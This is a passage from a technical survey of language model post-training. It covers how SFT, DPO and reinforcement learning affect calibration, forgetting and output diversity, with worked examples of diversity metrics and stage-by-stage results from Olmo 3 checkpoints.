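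Studies of models with published weights have since found the same pattern. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured calibration on meanings instead of tokens. They sampled many answers to each question at temperature 1, used another language model to group answers such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", and took the largest group's share as the confidence. Across models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters and four datasets, base models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Post-trained models were not, and neither were base models that reasoned step by step first.

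Their explanation is based on the training objective. If a model is 70 per cent confident on questions that it gets right 60 per cent of the time, lowering its confidence on those questions would reduce its cross-entropy loss. Training by prediction should make this simple correction, provided that the model can estimate its confidence before it starts to answer. With step-by-step reasoning it often cannot, because the answer depends on reasoning that it has not yet generated. Reinforcement learning has a different objective, which does not favour this correction. SFT does use cross-entropy, so on this account its effect should depend more on the examples and on how closely the test questions resemble them.

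*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared three model families on free-form factual questions, measuring confidence as the average probability of the response's tokens. The post-trained models were overconfident in all three families. In OLMo 2, which has checkpoints for each stage, every kind of post-training made calibration worse. The paper then used the base model to score the post-trained model's answers. The table shows the calibration error on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

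| Assistant | Its own probabilities | Base model's probabilities | Own, with a fitted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.173 | 0.031 | 0.023 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 0.341 | 0.112 | 0.090 |
| OLMo 2 7B Instruct | 0.212 | 0.027 | 0.029 |

The last column uses a single temperature, chosen using correct answers. Its strong results suggest that much of the miscalibration on this dataset is simple sharpening. Using the base models does not solve the problem on every dataset. On SQuAD, a harder dataset in this test, their scores still had errors of 0.21 to 0.32. The average token probability also mixes confidence in a fact with confidence in its wording, so a base model may score an assistant's answer lower partly because it would have phrased the answer differently.

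A low calibration error does not make a model useful either. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), further fine-tuning designed for calibration cut a DPO-trained model's error from 0.195 to 0.024. Training on the calibration term alone brought the error close to zero, but the model then guessed at random and got 25 per cent of the questions right. Researchers should therefore report accuracy alongside calibration.

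Sharpening may not be the only cause. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites evidence that the reward models used in RLHF often favour confident responses whether or not they are correct. It also cites a finding that the confidence instruction-tuned models state in words can be better calibrated than their token probabilities. A model with poorly calibrated token probabilities may therefore still have some information about its own uncertainty.

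### How far SFT and reinforcement learning move a model

The distance between two checkpoints may also predict which abilities a model loses. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools. For each task, they trained dozens of models by SFT and by GRPO with different settings, using the same prompts and no KL penalty. Among models with similar accuracy on the new task, GRPO left scores on unrelated benchmarks nearly unchanged, while SFT lowered them, most sharply for mathematics.

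To find out why, they built a task small enough to train a network on to completion hundreds of times. A simple network is given a handwritten digit and must name any digit of the same parity, so "2" is a correct response to an 8. The network had also learned to classify pictures of clothing, and they measured forgetting as its loss of accuracy on those pictures. The forward KL from the starting network to the tuned one, measured on the digit task alone, predicted forgetting with an $R^2$ of 0.96 (1 would be a perfect fit). Reverse KL reached 0.93 and total variation 0.80. Measures of change in the weights or internal activations reached at most 0.58.

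Lambert quotes the 0.96 without saying that it comes from the digit task. The figure for the language models was 0.71, which is still a strong relationship but leaves more than a quarter of the variation unexplained. The measure is practical because it requires only prompts from the new task, not a test of everything the model could do before.

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference between the methods to the source of the training responses. Suppose the starting model answers "sometimes" 30% of the time, "never" 10%, and a third answer 60%, and a new task counts only "sometimes" and "never" as correct. The closest fully correct distribution gives "sometimes" 75% and "never" 25%, at a reverse KL of 0.92 nats from the start. SFT on examples that all answer "never" leads to an equally correct distribution 2.30 nats away. Reinforcement learning reweights responses that the model already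 gives, which tends to lead to the nearer solution, whereas SFT moves the model toward its examples, however far they are from the starting distribution. In the experiments, the examples came from other models with their own response patterns, DeepSeek R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for science.

Several tests support this account. Training on the model's own correct responses, with no penalty for wrong ones, caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. A method that used wrong responses from another model caused about as much forgetting as SFT. On the digit task, SFT on labels chosen to stay as close as possible to the starting network caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning, and SFT on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning matched reinforcement learning. The advantage therefore comes more from the data than from the algorithm, and SFT causes more forgetting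 only when its examples are far from what the model would have produced.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that SFT forgets more than reinforcement learning, despite its "mode-covering" label. In simulations with bell curves, SFT could forget less when the starting distribution had one peak. With several peaks, which is closer to a real language model according to the paper, reinforcement learning could move one peak towards the new task and leave the others in place.

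Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy gradient training, the family that includes GRPO, converges to the closest fully correct distribution. The proof assumes that each update fits its target almost exactly and that the set of available models has a convenient mathematical shape. They acknowledge that real networks lack this shape. GX-Chen and colleagues' experiment with the numbers 1 and 2 suggests otherwise, because nearly every run dropped one of two equally rewarded answers. A model that goes from 60/40 to 100/0 on such a task has moved 0.51 nats, though it did not need to move at all. This is small compared with the 6.76 nats in the film-review test, so a model can stay close to its starting point in KL and still lose one of its two answers.

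## Measuring the variety of sampled responses

Researchers measure the variety of ideas by sampling several responses and comparing the texts, since token-level entropy doesn't capture it. This also works for closed models whose probabilities aren't available. Each metric turns a set of responses into a single number. Some metrics count repeated words and others compare meanings, so they can rank the same models differently.

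Suppose two models each receive the request "Suggest something to do on Sunday" four times.

| Model A: one idea in different words | Model B: four ideas in similar words |
|---|---|
| Take a walk in the woods | Spend the afternoon baking some bread |
| Go for a stroll among trees | Spend the afternoon learning some chess |
| Wander along a quiet forest path | Spend the afternoon visiting some friends |
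| Spend an hour hiking through woodland | Spend the afternoon repairing some furniture |

Someone looking for ideas would get more from model B.

### Counting words and phrases

An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive words. Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams in a set of responses divided by the total number of n-grams. Model A uses 22 different words out of 24, so its distinct-1 score is 0.92, while model B uses 12 out of 24 and scores 0.50. Their distinct-2 scores are 1.00 and 0.70.

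Longer texts repeat more words, which lowers their distinct-n. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, correct for this by dividing by the number of different words that random draws would produce. Their expectation-adjusted distinct score (EAD) is

$$\mathrm{EAD} = \frac{N}{V\left[1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{C}\right]}$$

where $N$ is the number of different words, $C$ is the total number of words and $V$ is the vocabulary size. For words drawn at random from a fixed vocabulary, EAD stays at about 1 however long the text is. In one test, two dialogue systems had the same distinct score, but the one with longer replies had a higher EAD and a higher diversity rating from people.

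The correction is only partial. It assumes that all words are equally common, and Liu and colleagues found that EAD still fell with length on Twitter posts. It also has almost no effect on longer n-grams if $V$ is set to the number of possible n-grams, as in *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026). A vocabulary of 30,000 allows 900 million word pairs, so random draws would almost never repeat one, and EAD nearly equals plain distinct-n.

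Distinct-n also mixes repetition within a response with similarity between responses. A base model that gets stuck repeating a sentence will score low even if its responses have nothing in common.

Self-BLEU, introduced in *Texygen* (2018), measures overlap between responses. BLEU was designed for machine translation. It calculates the share of one text's n-grams that also appear in another, combines the shares for several values of $n$ with a geometric mean, and penalises texts that are too short. Averaging over all pairs of $K$ responses gives

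$$\text{Self-BLEU} = \frac{1}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i \neq j}\mathrm{BLEU}(y_i, y_j)$$

A lower self-BLEU means more variety. Any two of model B's responses share four of their six words and two of their five word pairs, so with n-grams of up to two words its self-BLEU is $\sqrt{4/6 \times 2/5} = 0.52$. Model A's responses share no word pairs, so its self-BLEU is 0, the best possible score. The maximum n-gram length can also change a ranking. In *Texygen*'s results, the text generator LeakGAN looks more repetitive than TextGAN with n-grams of up to two words, less repetitive with up to three, and more repetitive with up to four.

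### Comparing meanings

Texts with similar meanings should have similar embeddings. The cosine similarity $s_{ij}$ of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Mean embedding distance is

$$D_{\text{emb}} = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}s_{ij}$$

For illustration, suppose an embedding model gives every pair of model A's responses a similarity of 0.9 and every pair of model B's a similarity of 0.3:

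$$S_A = \begin{pmatrix}1&0.9&0.9&0.9\\0.9&1&0.9&0.9\\0.9&0.9&1&0.9\\0.9&0.9&0.9&1\end{pmatrix} \qquad S_B = \begin{pmatrix}1&0.3&0.3&0.3\\0.3&1&0.3&0.3\\0.3&0.3&1&0.3\\0.3&0.3&0.3&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The mean distances are 0.10 and 0.70, so model B now looks far more varied.

An average over pairs can hide duplicates. If a model gives two unrelated ideas twice each, two of the six pairs have similarity 1 and four have similarity 0, so the mean distance is 0.67. Four loosely related ideas with a similarity of one third between every pair have the same mean distance.

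*The Vendi Score* (2022) proposes a metric that separates these cases by estimating an effective number of different responses. To calculate it, researchers divide the similarity matrix by $K$ and find its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. These are non-negative and sum to 1, so the formula treats them as probabilities and takes the exponential of their entropy:

$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

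The Vendi score is 2 for the two duplicated ideas and 3.46 for the four related ones. Model A's matrix has eigenvalues of 0.925, 0.025, 0.025 and 0.025, which give a score of 1.42. Model B's matrix has eigenvalues of 0.475, 0.175, 0.175 and 0.175, which give a score of 3.56.

A later version of the score adds an order $q$, which controls how much rare responses count. The formula above has order 1. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) recommends orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity and an infinite order for detecting duplicates. At order 2, if similarity is 1 for identical answers and 0 for all others, the score is the inverse of the collision probability in the sample.

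### Contradictions and program structure

Embeddings represent topic better than stance, so essays for and against a policy may get similar embeddings. *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference* (2022) instead uses a classifier that decides whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. A simple version of the score is

$$D_{\text{NLI}} = \frac{1}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i \neq j}(c_{ij}-e_{ij})$$

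where $c_{ij}$ is 1 for a contradiction, $e_{ij}$ is 1 for an entailment, and both are otherwise 0. If the classifier works well, model A should score close to −1, because its suggestions all imply one another. Model B should score close to 0, because baking bread neither implies nor contradicts learning chess.

Errors can raise this score. A model that guesses a different year each time someone asks when a battle took place contradicts itself in every pair of responses and gets the maximum score of 1. Karouzos and colleagues saw a possible case of this on school mathematics problems. When they turned off a model's reasoning, its entailment-based score rose from 0.70 to 0.87 (on a different scale, where 1 is the balance point), while its embedding distance stayed the same. Accuracy also fell, and they attribute the rise to a wider range of wrong answers.

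For code, researchers can compare syntax trees, which represent how a program's expressions and statements fit together. If $T_i$ is the collection of subtrees in program $i$, counting repeats, the distance between two programs is

$$d(i,j) = 1 - \frac{|T_i \cap T_j|}{|T_i \cup T_j|}$$

and the metric averages this over all pairs. Changing the spacing or the comments makes no difference, but replacing a loop with an equivalent built-in function does. Unused code also increases the distance, and a program with a syntax error may have no tree at all. Karouzos and colleagues therefore calculated it only on correct programs.

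The table collects the results for the Sunday example.

| Metric | Model A | Model B | More varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct words | 0.92 | 0.50 | A |
| Distinct word pairs | 1.00 | 0.70 | A |
| Self-BLEU, up to two words (lower is more varied) | 0 | 0.52 | A |
| Mean embedding distance | 0.10 | 0.70 | B |
| Contradiction minus entailment | −1 | 0 | B |
| Vendi score | 1.42 | 3.56 | B |

The same disagreement appears in real models. Karouzos and colleagues found that, on story prompts, EAD rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for its reasoning version, while the mean embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The reasoning model told more similar stories in more varied wording, though repetitive passages in the base model's output may also have lowered its EAD.

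### Per-prompt and across-prompt diversity

Any of these metrics can compare several responses to one prompt or responses to many different prompts. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, define both. For $N$ prompts, with $y_{i,j}$ the $j$-th response to prompt $i$ and $D$ the chosen metric,

$$D_{\text{per}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D(\{y_{i,1},\dots,y_{i,K}\}), \qquad D_{\text{across}} = D(\{y_{1,1},y_{2,1},\dots,y_{N,1}\})$$

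They used 500 prompts with 16 responses each, at a temperature of 1.

A model can lose one kind of diversity and keep the other. Suppose a model writes a suitable summary of each news article but repeats it word for word whenever it gets the same article. Its per-prompt diversity is zero, and its across-prompt diversity is high. The model in Christiano's anecdote, whose stories all ended at a wedding party, could have the opposite problem. Its stories for one prompt might still vary in characters and wording, while its stories for different prompts became more alike.

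For mean embedding distance, the two are connected. If every embedding has length 1, then on average

$$D_{\text{across}} = D_{\text{per}} + \text{the variance of the prompts' average embeddings}$$

If fine-tuning reduces per-prompt distance from 0.40 to 0.10 and raises the variance between prompts from 0.40 to 0.60, across-prompt distance falls from 0.80 to 0.70, even though the average responses to different prompts have moved further apart. Kirk and colleagues interpret a small across-prompt fall after RLHF as evidence that the model favours one style whatever the prompt. In their results, per-prompt diversity fell much more, so on the embedding metric it could account for the whole across-prompt fall. Reporting the difference between the two scores would help distinguish these explanations.

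### How scores rise or fall for the wrong reasons

The choice of embedding model can change a score considerably. If a second embedding model gave model B's responses a similarity of 0.65 instead of 0.3, the mean distance would fall from 0.70 to 0.35 and the Vendi score from 3.56 to 2.37. The Vendi score's "effective number" is therefore not a count of ideas. Scores are comparable only when they come from the same embedding model. Repeating the analysis with a second embedding model shows whether the ranking depends on which one is used.

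Most of these metrics are hard to apply to long responses. A single embedding has to represent a whole essay, and many embedding models cut off long texts. Entailment classifiers are usually trained on pairs of short texts, so Kirk and colleagues compared single sentences sampled from each response. Two essays may disagree completely even if the sampled sentences do not. Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful differences in diversity between their instruction-following models, and suspected that the metrics did not suit such long outputs.

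The number of sampled responses also affects some measures of variety. With a similarity of 0.3 between every pair, the Vendi score is 3.56 for four responses and 11.3 for sixteen. Mean embedding distance is 0.70 in both cases, because its expected value does not depend on the number of responses. Distinct-n usually falls as responses accumulate, since later ones reuse earlier words. Researchers should therefore use the same number of responses for every model, including after removing incorrect answers.

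Diversity metrics can count incoherent text as variety. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025) shuffled the words within ordinary sentences written by GPT-4 Turbo. They also asked the model for grammatical sentences that made no sense.

| Metric (higher is more varied) | Ordinary | Shuffled words | Nonsensical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − self-BLEU, up to three words | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
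| Distinct four-word sequences | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Mean embedding distance | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.42 |

Shuffling mainly raised the n-gram scores, while nonsense mainly raised the embedding distance. Using both kinds of metric does not solve the problem, so quality needs a separate check.

### Agreement with human judgements

*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) tested whether diversity metrics detect differences in content. Crowd workers wrote five responses to a prompt, making the content as different as possible, then chose one response and rephrased it five times. A good metric should give the first set a higher score. The table shows how often each metric could tell the two types of set apart, using its best cut-off. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

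| Measure | Story endings | Replies to comments | Three-word prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct n-grams | 77% | 67% | 68% |
| Embedding distance (Sentence-BERT) | 90% | 79% | 81% |
| Ratings by other people | 95% | 81% | 89% |

When Tevet and Berant varied the sampling temperature, distinct n-grams tracked temperature more closely than human ratings did. They concluded that temperature mainly changes wording. A metric therefore can't be assumed to measure variety of ideas just because it rises with temperature.

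Embedding-based metrics also did better in newer tests, though not on every task. Zhang, Peng and Bollegala compared twelve metrics with GPT-4o's judgement of which of two sets was more diverse. On sentences about everyday situations, an embedding-based Vendi score matched GPT-4o's judgement for 73 to 81 per cent of pairs, and self-BLEU for 48 to 53 per cent. On explanations of why a statement makes no sense, each metric matched GPT-4o's judgement about 77 per cent of the time. GPT-4o is an imperfect standard, because it agreed with individual human annotators on only 80.6 per cent of a sample.

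Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* that the task determines which differences between responses are meaningful. For a mathematics problem, a meaningful difference may be a different solution method, and for a story, a different plot or setting. Eleven people marked 105 pairs of responses as the same or different. The rank correlation with the majority's answer was 0.63 for comparisons of vocabulary, 0.78 for comparisons of embeddings, and 0.90 to 0.94 for language models told which differences matter for the task. The language models' advantage may be smaller in practice, because they were also given the correct task category and each category had only 15 pairs.

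Language models are less reliable at rating whole sets of responses than single ones. In *One Model, Many Modes* (2026), five models scored the quality and novelty of single responses and the diversity of sets of ten. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.59 for quality, 0.65 for novelty and 0.39 for diversity. The order of presentation also affects their judgements. When Zhang, Peng and Bollegala asked GPT-4o to choose the more diverse of two sets, it chose the second 87 per cent of the time, although the order was randomised, so they switched to scoring each set separately.

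*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) reports that a language model's judgements of diversity were highly correlated with people's on 18 prompts. The language model and the people preferred the same fine-tuned model by nearly the same average margin, but the correlation between their published scores for individual prompts is only about 0.41. This supports using the language model to judge average diversity over many prompts, but not diversity on a single prompt.

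In pilot tests, Tevet and Berant found that people gave low diversity ratings to sets of responses that were varied but badly written. They therefore asked raters to score quality first, then ignore it when rating diversity. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) suggests this bias as one reason a method did worse with human raters than on automatic metrics.

### Grouping equivalent responses

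*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts how many usefully different responses a model gives. It treats two responses as equivalent if a user who had seen one would gain little from the other, such as two stories with the same plot but different character names. The benchmark has 1,100 prompts that allow many good answers. The researchers wrote 100 of them and took the other 1,000 from conversations with ChatGPT.

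They labelled 1,000 pairs of responses as equivalent or different and trained a classifier on them. To group ten responses, the program uses the classifier to compare each one with a random member of every existing group. It adds the response to the first group that matches, or starts a new group if none does. The number of groups is the score, $\text{distinct}_{10}$.

In 2025, GPT-4o averaged 2.88 groups and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.76. The small model Llama 3.2 1B had the highest average, 6.74. Eight of the researchers also answered the 100 prompts they had written, each giving one answer per prompt. Together, their answers were more varied than those of most of the models.

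The classifier agreed with human labels on 79 per cent of 100 test pairs according to the main text, but 71 per cent according to the appendix. Such errors narrow the measured gap between models with varied responses and models with repetitive ones. If the classifier wrongly separated 10 per cent of equivalent pairs, a model whose responses all expressed one idea would average about 1.6 groups. If it wrongly merged 10 per cent of different pairs, a model whose responses expressed ten different ideas would average about 7. The type of text also matters, and *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) trained a separate classifier for mathematics.

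To avoid rewarding bad responses, *NoveltyBench* has a second score that combines variety with quality:

$$U = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, n_i\, u_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = 0.8^{\,i-1}$$

Here $u_i$ is the quality of response $i$ from 1 to 10, and $n_i$ is 1 if the response starts a new group and 0 otherwise. The weights $w_i$ shrink because the researchers assume that after each response a user has an 80 per cent chance of asking for another. A model that gave one perfect answer ten times would have a utility of 2.24. Llama 3.2 1B had a utility of only 2.81 despite its many groups, while Gemma 2 2B, with 5.66 groups, had the highest at 4.63.

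### Choosing metrics for the question

Studies of "diversity" measure several different properties. Dhingra shows that the word covers varied answers to repeated requests, several viewpoints within one response, similarity between different companies' models, and the representation of social groups. For example, a base model might give one of three opinions each time, while its fine-tuned version lists all three in every response. The fine-tuned model's answers to the same prompt would hardly vary, but each user would see more opinions than with the base model.

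Karouzos and colleagues add that measuring how much responses vary does not show whose perspectives they include. A model could keep the same embedding distance between responses while replacing a minority opinion with more variations on the majority one. Detecting this requires labeling the opinions. Researchers should therefore state which kind of variety they mean and choose metrics that measure it.

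| Question | Metrics to report | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Has the wording become more uniform? | EAD on single words, and self-BLEU | Compare responses of similar length |
| Does asking again produce new ideas? | Per-prompt embedding distance and Vendi score, with human grouping of a sample | Use a second embedding model, and measure quality |
| Are responses alike whatever the prompt? | Across-prompt and per-prompt embedding distance, and the difference between them | Use the same varied set of prompts for every model |
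| Do responses take different positions? | Contradiction minus entailment, and the share of each position | Separate real disagreement from factual errors |
| Does the model solve problems in different ways? | Syntax-tree distance for code, and groups of equivalent methods for mathematics | Use equal numbers of correct answers |
| How many useful alternatives does a user get? | *NoveltyBench*'s distinct and utility scores | Test the classifier on the study's own type of text |

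## Which training stage narrows outputs, and how much of the loss is removed error

Researchers can find out which stage of post-training narrowed a model's outputs by measuring diversity at a checkpoint from every stage and subtracting each value from the one before. Suppose a base model has a mean embedding distance of 0.50, its SFT checkpoint 0.30 and its DPO checkpoint 0.24. SFT removed 40 per cent of the base model's diversity, and DPO removed another 12 per cent, which is a fifth of what remained after SFT. Percentages of the base model's diversity can be added across stages, but they make the effects of later stages look small because those stages have less diversity to remove.

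Some of the responses lost in fine-tuning may have been wrong, or not answers at all. Losing those improves the model, so researchers also need to measure how much of the loss of diversity remains when they compare only good responses.

### RLHF against SFT on Reddit summaries

In an early controlled comparison, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained the base model LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts, first by SFT on about 120,000 posts with summaries. They then applied RLHF with a reward model fitted to about 64,000 human comparisons and a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.05$. They sampled 16 summaries per post from each model for 500 posts.

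RLHF cut per-prompt diversity well below the SFT model's on two of three metrics, distinct n-grams (EAD) and embedding distance. The third metric, based on contradiction and entailment, showed no meaningful difference. Across-prompt diversity fell only slightly. GPT-4 also judged the RLHF model's summaries better than the SFT model's. A second family of models showed the same trends at several sizes.

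To separate the reward model's effect from the training algorithm's, the researchers also tested best-of-16 sampling from the SFT model with the same reward model. The chosen summaries were about as diverse across prompts as ordinary SFT summaries, or more so, on the same two metrics. The reward model alone therefore does not explain why the RLHF model's summaries of different posts became more alike.

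Increasing the KL penalty in RLHF reduced per-prompt diversity further, and also reduced quality. In theory, a larger penalty should increase diversity because it keeps the RLHF model closer to the SFT model, which was more varied. Runs with different penalties may stop at different distances from their optimum, but nobody has shown that this explains the result.

The experiment does not show how much diversity SFT removed, because the diversity comparison left out the base model. On general instructions, the same metrics showed no meaningful difference between SFT and RLHF. The training data may help explain this, as may response length. The SFT model in that test was trained on responses from text-davinci-003, an RLHF model. If those responses were already narrow, the SFT model would have learned to produce similarly narrow responses, leaving less diversity for RLHF to remove.

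In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, O'Mahony and colleagues (2024) measured the diversity of next-token predictions and of finished responses separately at every step of a controlled training pipeline. They found that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently. Researchers who measure only token entropy may therefore attribute the loss of diversity to a different stage than those who compare whole texts.

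### Stage by stage through Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues published a much broader comparison in April 2026. They tested 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, including summarisation, code, mathematics, stories and questions about values. They drew 16 responses to each prompt and used four metrics: EAD, embedding distance, contradiction and entailment, and the Vendi score.

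The checkpoints come from one base model and belong to three lines:

- Think models reason at length before answering. Their SFT data are about 2.3 million examples written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.
- Instruct models answer directly. Their 2.2 million SFT examples come from more sources, including three versions of GPT.
- RL-Zero models skip SFT and DPO and go straight from the base model to RLVR.

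Think and Instruct both go through SFT, DPO and RLVR. The table shows how much the per-prompt embedding distance changes at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance, averaged over the tasks.

| Line | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The −38 for Instruct is a misleading measure of its SFT stage, which started from the Think line's SFT checkpoint rather than the base model. That checkpoint had only 38 per cent of the base model's diversity, and by the end of Instruct's SFT the figure was 62 per cent. This round of SFT therefore made the outputs about 60 per cent more diverse.

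DPO removed about a tenth of the remaining diversity in Think and more than a third in Instruct. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this difference mainly to Think having little diversity left to lose. However, the Instruct line's DPO data also included extra preference pairs, some judged by GPT models, so the data may have contributed.

The effect of each stage varies widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Instruct lost 39 per cent of the base model's diversity at SFT, regained 21 at DPO and lost 37 at RLVR. On CRUXEval, where the model predicts a program's output, SFT removed only 9 per cent and DPO 63. A study that used only one of these tasks would therefore have misidentified the stage that reduces diversity most on the other.

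The metrics also conflict. On stories, as the previous section described, Think's wording became more varied while its embedding distance fell by more than half. The Vendi score also fell, from 6.9 effective stories out of 16 for the base model to 2.6 for Think. A reader who asks Think for 16 stories therefore gets less choice, although the individual stories are better, with a language model judge preferring them to the base model's 97 per cent of the time.

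RL-Zero's 93 per cent is weak evidence that reinforcement learning is harmless without SFT and DPO, because most of these models also improved little. They solved 50 to 61 per cent of GSM8K problems on the first try, against 56 per cent for the base model and 93 per cent for Think, and their stories did about as well as the base model's. One exception, which was trained longer on code, solved 67 per cent of the problems in HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, against 2 per cent for the base model. Its embedding distance was slightly higher than the base model's over all responses, at 0.44 against 0.41, but lower among correct programs, at 0.07 against 0.12.

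### How far the Olmo results reach

The study's reinforcement learning stage uses RLVR without a KL penalty, so the small changes in the last training column are not evidence that RLHF does not narrow outputs. DPO is the only stage in the study that trains on preference pairs.

The study used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95 throughout. To check whether the temperature mattered, Karouzos and colleagues also sampled the base model at its recommended settings, a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.7. Its average embedding distance rose from 0.323 to 0.368, a difference they considered small beside a 62 per cent loss. But the lower top-p works against the higher temperature, so the check does not isolate the effect of temperature. It also covers only the base model, and the fine-tuned models may respond differently.

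They also report that length does not explain the differences in diversity, since tasks with longer responses were not consistently more or less diverse. This comparison averages over all the models, so a change in length could still have affected a particular model's score.

Other models differ in which training stage narrows outputs most. The branching factor of OLMo 2, an earlier generation, fell most at SFT in the 7-billion-parameter version and at DPO in the 13-billion-parameter version. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, sampled the 7-billion-parameter version at a temperature of 1 with no top-p filter and found that diversity fell at every stage, including RLVR. In Think, RLVR raised diversity slightly.

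Their metric works differently from those in the previous section. A separate base model reads all but one of the responses to a prompt, then predicts the remaining one. If the responses are alike, the last one contains few surprises. The score is

$$D = C \times a_n, \qquad C = 2^{-\bar h}$$

where $a_n$ is the surprise in the last response, in bits per byte of text, and $\bar h$ is the average surprise when the scoring model reads each response alone. The factor $C$ keeps random noise from scoring well.

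This metric can detect shared patterns that an embedding misses, but it also depends on how predictable each response is by itself. If responses have nothing in common, $a_n$ equals $\bar h$. The score is then 0.50 at 1 bit per byte and 0.40 at 0.6 bits. A training stage that made prose more predictable without making responses more alike would therefore appear to reduce diversity. Khoriaty and colleagues also limited responses to 100 tokens, so their result is mainly about how responses begin.

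### Separating errors from narrowing

Suppose a base model solves a problem by method A 40 per cent of the time and by method B 20 per cent. The other 40 per cent of its answers are wrong, and no two wrong answers are the same. Two answers sampled from the model therefore differ 80 per cent of the time. After training, the model makes no mistakes and uses the two methods in the same two-to-one ratio. Two answers now differ only 44 per cent of the time, but the model has lost no useful variety, because two correct answers from the base model also differed 44 per cent of the time.

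If training instead leads the model to use method A 95 per cent of the time, two answers differ 9.5 per cent of the time. That rate falls by 70.5 percentage points across all answers and by 34.9 points among correct answers, so about half of the total fall is narrowing and the rest is removed error.

Karouzos and colleagues made this calculation with embedding distance on six tasks that a program can grade. They report that 83 per cent of the fall in distance persists among correct responses on IFEval, which tests whether a response follows instructions about its format, and 38 per cent on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. Their published scores for the finished models give higher shares, which the table calculates by dividing the fall among correct responses by the fall among all responses.

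| Task | Share of the fall that persists, Think | Share of the fall that persists, Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 95% | 91% |
| GSM8K | 70% | 65% |
| Algebra | 71% | 70% |
| Geometry | 71% | 60% |
| MBPP | 65% | 62% |

The discrepancy matters most for MBPP. If 38 per cent of the loss persists among correct programs, most of the loss is removed error, but if 62 to 65 per cent persists, most of it is narrowing. The 38 per cent may be the complement of the intended figure, since it matches the share of Instruct's fall that disappears among correct programs. On HumanEval, the persisting share is about 10 per cent or less according to both the text and the scores.

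The HumanEval result has a different weakness, since it compares the models on different sets of problems. The base model found a correct program within 16 tries on only 14 per cent of the 164 problems. A diversity score needs at least two correct programs, so the base model's score comes from at most 23 problems, probably easy ones, while the assistants' scores cover most of the set. Easy problems may allow fewer solutions, which would make the base model's correct programs look less varied than they would on the whole set. Comparing two models only on problems that both solved at least twice would be safer.

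The definition of a correct response also affects how much of the lost diversity counts as removed error. On IFEval, a response passes if it obeys the format instructions, even if its content is poor. Some of the diversity lost among passing responses may therefore come from removing bad answers that had the right format.

The measured loss also depends on the metric. By syntax-tree distance, Instruct's correct programs on HumanEval were as varied as the base model's, with both scoring 0.59. On MBPP, the score fell from 0.93 for the base model to 0.69 for Instruct and 0.59 for Think.

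### Does the lost variety cost correct answers?

Repeated sampling is a more practical test. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ responses is correct. Suppose one model solves every problem half the time, and another always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50 per cent. With 16 tries, the first model solves almost every problem, while the second still solves half.

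*Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (2025) found that SFT on reasoning tasks raised pass@1 but quickly lowered pass@k, and that reinforcement learning did not restore pass@k. The Olmo 3 results show smaller losses. On the mathematics and code-writing tasks, the finished models' pass@16 was close to the base model's or above it. The largest loss was on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The base model answered 28.5 per cent of them correctly at least once in 16 tries, and the finished models about 19 per cent.

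Sampling several answers also helped the finished models less. When Karouzos and colleagues took the most common of 16 answers on GSM8K, accuracy rose by 24 percentage points for the base model and 0.4 for Think. Think had little room to improve, since it was already right 93 per cent of the time. A fairer comparison is between an RL-Zero model and Think with its reasoning turned off, which were both about 49 per cent accurate in algebra. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were about twice as varied, and taking the most common answer raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for Think.

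### Several views in one answer

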